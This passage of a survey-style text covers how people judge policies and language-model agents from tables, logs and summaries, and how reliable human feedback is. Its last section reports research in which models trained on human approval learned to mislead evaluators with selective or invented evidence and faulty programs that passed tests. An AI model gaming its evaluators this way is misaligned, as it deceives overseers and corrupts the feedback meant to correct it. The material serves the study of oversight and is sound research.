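The weights people state beforehand may not be the right ones. "Safety matters more than noise" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much safety and how much noise. A person who sees that one robot is barely safer but extremely loud has good reason to pay more attention to noise. To show that comparing distorts people's values, an experiment would have to hold the ranges of outcomes fixed and find that people later regretted their choice or reversed it after reflection. Dissatisfaction with the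 experience is weaker evidence, because a hard choice can be unpleasant even when the person gets it right.

Columbia Business School describes a related effect in an experiment where people chose a doctor. When one doctor had a shorter waiting time and the other had evening and weekend appointments, people barely considered home visits. When one doctor was better on both counts but did not make home visits, people gave home visits much more weight. The trivial attribute gained importance in the easier choice, which looks like the opposite of the blurring effect. The two effects may still share a cause, because home visits were the only thing people had to give up by choosing the better doctor.

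Either way, a row's importance depends on the other rows, whereas a linear model gives it one fixed weight. This makes it harder to judge whether overlap helps. Jonker and colleagues found that overlap reduced the emphasis people placed on the first and last rows and spread their attention more evenly. They consider this an improvement, and it probably is when people were favouring a row because of its position. But when overlap removes the important differences between policies, people may make too much of the trivial ones, which could also make the weights more even.

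In *Decision Quicksand*, Sela and Berger (2012) report four studies supporting the idea that people treat difficulty as a sign of importance. If a choice feels unexpectedly hard, even for an incidental reason, people may infer that it matters and spend longer on it. A badly laid-out table could therefore slow people's answers, and an engineer could mistake the delay for a sign that they found the robots almost equally good.

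Wording can also affect people's choices. In *Survival or Mortality*, people saw the same risk as either a chance of surviving or a chance of dying. They based their choices on that row alone significantly more often when it gave survival, and the wording also affected the estimated weights of all the other attributes. Johnston's tables gave survival, so showing death rates for the same policies might have led to different recommendations. Recommendations about the robot might also change if a table listed deliveries without a close pass instead of deliveries with one. Hao and Lewis, in *Ethical choice reversals*, also found that context could reverse people's choices when they traded one group's welfare against another's, as people must do when choosing between bed-allocation policies.

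### Attributes of the policy itself

A table can show properties of a whole policy that no clip of a single run could show, such as the length of a decision tree. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers policies in this form, which people can read as a series of yes-or-no tests. A user might accept slightly worse performance in return for a shorter tree that is easier to check.

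Their system, PASTEL, describes each tree by four attributes: its reward, its depth, its number of end points, and whether it uses a particular input or action. The system keeps several estimates of the weights the user gives these attributes. It asks the user to compare pairs of trees where choosing one would change the estimates in a very different direction from choosing the other. After each answer, it creates new trees to suit the updated estimates by swapping branches between trees and making random changes. The user's answers therefore affect which policies are available to compare, whereas Johnston's participants chose among a fixed set of 25.

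Milani and colleagues used only simulated users, testing 35 sets of weights on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and steering around potholes. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable match with the user's weights, PASTEL scored 0.99 after 20 questions on the first task and 0.98 after 40 on the second. Random questions did almost as well (0.99 and 0.97), which contrasts with Johnston's result, but the random pairs also came from a set that the system had already filtered.

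The filter removes any tree that another tree beats or equals on every attribute, because a choice with an obvious winner reveals little about trade-offs. Milani and colleagues say their method reduces the burden on users, meaning that it needs fewer questions. But the filter leaves only the harder comparisons, so each question may take more effort, which tests with simulated users can't measure. An engineer working with people might keep one obvious comparison to check that they are paying attention, as the diabetes survey did.

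### Who chooses the rows

Researchers usually decide which attributes go into the table, with varying amounts of help. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* reviews 18 studies. Researchers took attributes from earlier literature in 17 of them, used interviews or focus groups in 11, and consulted experts in nine. For *Preferences for TB treatment and support delivery models*, researchers started with 18 possible attributes and cut them to six after consulting stakeholders, so that respondents would be less likely to ignore some. The shorter table makes the survey easier to answer, but respondents could not express a preference about the other 12 attributes.

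Milani and colleagues assume that their attributes capture everything a user cares about. That is a strong assumption for something like interpretability, because two trees with 12 end points each may differ greatly in how easy they are to follow if only one uses familiar tests.

Johnston's system also used two numbers, hidden from participants, that measured how unequal survival and access to beds were across age groups. The researchers left them out of the display because the numbers are hard to interpret. Participants could form an impression of inequality from the rows they saw, but the system might still attribute a concern for equality to someone who only wanted to help one age group.

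The numbers depended on assumptions that the table left out. The simulation gave every patient waiting for a bed the same chance of dying, regardless of age. If older patients die sooner without a bed, the survival rows are wrong, and readers could not tell this from the table. Some rows also overlap, because overall survival combines the survival rates of the six age groups. A policy that saves more young patients therefore improves at least two survival rows as well as life-years, so someone who counts the rows in a policy's favour would count the same lives several times.

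The table did not show the policies' rules. Because the researchers drew the trees' cut-offs at random, a policy could give a 41-year-old priority over a 39-year-old for no medical reason, and the averages for each age group would not show this. People who object to ranking patients by age at all could not express that objection by choosing a column. Johnston and colleagues suggest first asking stakeholders which features the table should contain, which would help with outcomes that people can name in advance. To let people object to the rule, the engineer would have to print it beside the table. A three-level tree fits in a few lines, but a delivery robot's policy usually won't.

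## Human feedback on language models and their agents

Suppose the hospital adds an assistant built on a language model, a program that generates text. The assistant answers staff's questions about long documents and books rides home for patients. The engineer trains it the same way as the robot, by showing a nurse two answers to the same question, or two records of the assistant doing the same job, and asking which is better.

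A trajectory is the record of a job. It lists the messages between the patient and the assistant, each tool call (a request to another program, such as a map or a booking system) and its result. If the assistant's final message says only that a car will arrive at 3:10, the nurse has to look through the record to find out whether the car has room for a wheelchair.

Most of an agent's record doesn't help a person check its answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The runs averaged 12 steps, only three of which contained evidence a person would need to check the answer. Two researchers spent about 20 hours finding those steps, or roughly 12 minutes per run. Research agents leave much longer records. The 28 runs in *Atlas* (2026) lasted 84 minutes on average and contained about 170 items each. Someone who spent ten seconds on each item would need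 about 57 minutes to compare two of those runs.

### Judging time and agreement

Long answers are slow to compare even when no tools are involved. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators given a difficult question and a source document took 419 seconds to choose the better of two long answers. *ProactBench* (2026) reports a median of 241 seconds for a single rating.

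All four of CH-Wang's annotators judged the same 100 items, and their agreement on which answer was better had a kappa of 0.47. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If both answers were equally popular overall, a kappa of 0.47 would mean two annotators made the same choice about 74% of the time. That could happen if the annotators all had the same preferences but made mistakes on 16% of their answers, or if they answered carefully but had different preferences.

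People take longer and make more errors when judging harder material. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people checked the facts in 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model, taking about 2.4 minutes per sentence. Later experiments used only the third of the sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident, and people took about 4.2 minutes per sentence. Most of those later groups also had AI output to read, so difficulty may not explain the whole slowdown. In the first experiment, the majority vote was right for 80.6% of all sentences but for only 71.3% of the 280 on which the AI was least confident.

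None of these studies varied an answer's length while holding its difficulty constant, so they can't show how quickly agreement falls as answers get longer.

High agreement between raters doesn't necessarily mean they judged the work correctly. For *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), two raters passed or failed each business agent's reply without seeing any tool calls or results, and they agreed 88.9% of the time. Without that information, two people could agree that "your car is booked" is a clear, polite reply and both miss that the booking failed.

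### Checking an agent's run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in agents' records, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, people used an agent that displays a written log and screenshots of its work. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

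The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognised that it was wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The checklist took the longest, at nearly nine minutes per run, including time spent thinking aloud. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative.

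In the third study, people used either the ordinary log or a log linked to an improved checklist. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of HANSEL, which picks out the web pages an agent relied on, restores the filters it used and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people each checked eight runs, half with HANSEL and half with the ordinary log and source links.

| Measure | Log | Log with checklist | Log and source links | HANSEL |
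|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per run | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct judgements or answers | 72.9% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL's times cover only the runs that people got right. Neither study found a clear gain in accuracy, though both were too small to rule out a useful one. HANSEL clearly saved time, and the checklist probably helped people find errors faster. As in the Pac-Man and Frogger experiments, people's confidence predicted their accuracy poorly. People who wrongly accepted an answer rated their confidence at 4.82 with the checklist and 3.64 without it.

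In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agents' runs, and a new display also saved them about a minute on two of the five types of question. Everyday checking may be less thorough than in any of these studies. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking their agents' work instead of reviewing it in full.

### Splitting answers into claims

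Lyu's labelling system for robot videos pointed people to moments they might have missed. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to text. Its interface uses a language model to split each answer into claims, each containing one piece of information. It fades the claims that seem less relevant to the question and draws labelled links between similar claims in the two answers. If both answers give a dose for the same medicine, the nurse sees a line joining the two doses.

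In an online study, 160 people made five comparisons with DxHF and five with plain text. Their choices matched a reference label 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with plain text (p = 0.03). DxHF added 18 seconds to the average comparison. It helped more when people were unsure, with the gain rising from 4.7 to 6.4 percentage points after Shi and colleagues excluded people who gave their certainty the top rating.

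Guessing would match the label half the time, so these comparisons were hard in either format. The small gain in agreement still doubles the information a choice can carry about the label, from at most 0.039 bits at 61.6% agreement to 0.078 bits at 66.3%. DxHF would therefore give more information per minute whenever an ordinary comparison took longer than 18 seconds, which seems likely when each response has at least five sentences.

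The reference labels came from a public dataset of other people's preferences, so accuracy here means agreeing with those people. Shi and colleagues removed questions that required specialist knowledge, and they removed pairs of answers that differed in length by more than 30 words. They say the design is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people might stop reading the answers as a whole.

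A smaller study with 36 people tested the features separately. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full interface, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the fading. Each person made only three comparisons per version, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

### Marking what people dislike

CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the passages they liked or disliked in each answer, tick reasons, and then choose the better answer. This took 455 seconds, only 9% longer than choosing without highlighting or giving reasons, probably because people had to read both answers closely anyway.

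Annotators marked an average of 4.7 passages they disliked per answer. A language model then rewrote the answer, fixing one of these passages at a time, and each version formed a training pair with the one before it. The extra 36 seconds therefore yielded about ten comparisons instead of one.

These pairs also involve fewer trade-offs than two independent answers, since each rewrite is meant to fix one flaw and leave the rest alone. The limitation is the same as when Merker's system told people which feature to look at. If a rewrite adds a missing warning about a medicine, the engineer learns that the nurse wants the warning, but not how much extra length she would accept to get it.

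Human judges then compared answers from models trained in different ways, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings. The model trained on ordinary choices scored 1465, and the one trained on the step-by-step rewrites scored 1634. That gap implies that people would prefer the second model's answers about 73% of the time, with a plausible range of 51% to 81%. A model trained only on each answer's first and last versions scored 1612, which was not significantly different from 1634. The benefit therefore came mostly from the quality of the rewrites, and more pairs added little.

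It is less clear how much of that quality came from the annotators. The researchers didn't train any model on rewrites made without the annotators' marks, so a language model told just to improve each answer might have produced some of the same gain. They also used a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, and say they don't know whether the method would improve the strongest models.

Annotators almost never marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues don't consider this a sign of disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every flaw and might have endorsed one another's marks if asked, though the researchers didn't test this.

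### Comparing only successful runs

When people compare two agents' runs, they have to judge both whether each agent did the job and how much trouble it caused along the way. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) separated these questions in *RideWay*. They had 24 language models book rides in a simulated Chinese ride-hailing service, with another language model playing the passenger. Three further models checked each run against a list of requirements and the state of the booking system, and a run passed if at least two approved it. Annotators saw only pairs of passing runs on the same task and said which was more efficient.

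This makes the nurse's job much easier. She doesn't have to check that the car has room for a wheelchair, or decide how many extra messages she would put up with to get the right car. What remains is a comparison of effort. For each task, Han and colleagues had people play the agent and recorded how many messages and tool calls they typically needed. Anything above those numbers counted as extra. From 320 votes, the researchers estimated the cost of a run as

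$$C = 0.1235 \times (\text{extra tool calls}) + 0.2448 \times (\text{extra messages})$$

These penalties go into the Bradley-Terry formula, which makes people more likely to prefer the run with the lower penalty. An extra message to the passenger counts about twice as much as an extra tool call (90% interval 1.4 to 3.0 times). Suppose one run makes four extra map searches and another sends the patient two extra messages. Each has a penalty of 0.49, so the model predicts an even split. If the second run sent six extra messages, its penalty would be 1.47, and the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer the first.

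On 14 new tasks, the formula predicted 78.7% of annotators' clear preferences. It was right 90.6% of the time when the runs differed in messages. When they differed only in tool calls, it was right just half the time, and people chose the run with more calls exactly as often as the run with fewer.

A second annotator judged 23 tool-only pairs and agreed with the first on 78.3% of them, so their choices weren't random. Both could apparently tell from the record whether an extra search had wasted time or checked something the passenger cared about, which a count of tool calls can't show.

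The method depends on the automatic success check. One person rechecked 75 runs and agreed with the panel on 90.7% of them. The panel had wrongly passed two and wrongly failed five, all from the weaker models. If it passed about half of the 75, then roughly 5% of passing runs were really failures, and about one pair in ten would contain a failure.

Those failures could also bias the comparisons. An agent that never asks whether the patient uses a wheelchair sends fewer messages. If the panel misses the omission and the nurse trusts the panel, she may reward the shortcut as efficient.

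Filtering out failures also leaves the engineer with no evidence of how people weigh success against effort. RideWay scores a successful run as e to the power −C and a failed run as zero. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but always sends two extra messages would average 0.55. An agent that succeeds only 60% of the time, with no extra effort, would average 0.60 and rank higher. Few patients would want that agent, but the annotators couldn't express this because they never compared a success with a failure. In the study, the model with the highest success rate (87%) came tenth on this score.

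Han and colleagues say the score should complement measures of correctness, safety and satisfaction. Most of the preference labels came from one annotator, so the two-to-one ratio may partly reflect that person's tastes.

### Missing a fact and weighing a value

The aquarium task in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues involved both kinds of difficulty. Some people missed the fact that the agent had estimated the child's price. The aquarium's prices also varied by day, and the three people who noticed this wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. They couldn't have decided which to use by rereading the log. In another task, the agent found five of six relevant recipes, and one participant noticed but thought five was probably good enough.

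As with the robot, a better summary mainly helps people notice facts they would otherwise miss, such as the estimated price. It can also show them that there is a choice to make, for example when one agent found five recipes in two minutes and another found all six in ten, but they still have to decide whether the sixth recipe is worth eight more minutes. The checklist in the third study listed the agent's assumptions, and three people disagreed with some of them.

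This distinction affects what the engineer should do when raters disagree. If one nurse missed an error, more time or a clearer display should help the two nurses agree. If one wants short answers and the other wants thorough ones, a clearer display won't help, and an assistant trained on the average of their preferences may suit neither. The engineer could show both nurses a list of every known error and ask again. Any remaining disagreement would probably be about values.

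The DxHF result does not show whether people matched the reference labels more often because they noticed more or because the highlighting moved them all towards the same criteria.

### Help from another AI system

Another AI system could help people check, since they miss so much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that people and AI systems with complementary strengths should be able to judge better together than either could alone. It also warns that people might always defer to an AI that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

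Jain and colleagues tested both possibilities by giving separate groups of raters different parts of the AI fact-checker's output. The table shows how often raters were right on the sentences where the AI was least confident.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

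The full output helped most when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When the researchers used the AI's verdicts for sentences it was confident about and the majority vote of people with quotations for the rest, 91.3% of the final ratings were right, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

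The benefit did not last into a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice and their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. An engineer would therefore have to keep testing whether the help still works.

Assistance from an AI may also do little to help people catch its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, with an explanation for each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI got right and by 5.3 on those it got wrong, and the second gain could be due to chance. The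 test used only 122 questions, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

The objection is stronger for questions of taste or values. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled subjective material, some of them with a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't save time, but they made people more confident and moved their labels closer to the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade models, scores for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who relied on such labels could mistake the model's influence on people for agreement with their own judgments.

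Moving towards an AI's answer can be an improvement when people are checking facts. But if a nurse is asked how blunt an assistant should be with a frightened patient, and she moves towards an AI's suggestion, no fact can show that the suggestion corrected her. An engineer who trains the assistant on her answer may end up teaching it another model's preferences.

Hiding the AI's verdict reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because a person or system still chooses what people see. DxHF gives no verdict, but it might fade the advice to ask a pharmacist. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the system could introduce bias, so they keep the original answers available. An engineer could also give a random share of comparisons to people without any help and check whether their preferences differ.

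### Training on mistaken approval

Random rating mistakes tend to average out over many ratings, but systematic ones don't. Suppose nurses rate an assistant that answers half of its questions correctly and can't easily do better. They approve 80% of correct answers, 20% of wrong answers with no explanation and 70% of wrong answers with a confident explanation. If training adds a confident explanation to every wrong answer, approval rises from 50% to 75%, while accuracy stays at 50%.

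Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) by measuring approval and correctness separately. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens), far more than most people can read in that time. For programming problems, they had ten minutes and could run the program on their own test cases. The researchers used three rewards for training.

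| Task and reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Evaluators' error rate before training | Error rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward learned from judges with no time limit | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward learned from chatbot users' choices | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained models gave selective or invented evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

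This is strong evidence that training for approval can make mistakes harder to catch, but weaker evidence about the effect of hurrying. The people with the three-minute limit judged the models only after training, while the first reward came from judges who had no limit. The programming reward is closer to a hurried judgement, because the researchers based it on a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, but it was still an automatic stand-in for human judgement. All the models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters.

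Approval can also differ from quality without further training. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) varied how it presented language models to users, and had separate raters score the resulting work without knowing the model or presentation. Users' own evaluations reflected their expectations more than the models' performance. If the engineer tells nurses that one assistant is the new, improved version, their preference for it may have little to do with the quality of its answers.

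After each round of training, the engineer could have experts check a small random sample of the assistant's work, with no time limit, to detect whether approval is rising without quality. This works for facts, programs and bookings, where careful checking can establish what is right. If nurses increasingly approve of longer or more reassuring replies, experts can check that the replies are true, but they can't tell from the facts alone whether the nurses' tastes have changed or the assistant has found a weakness in their judgement.
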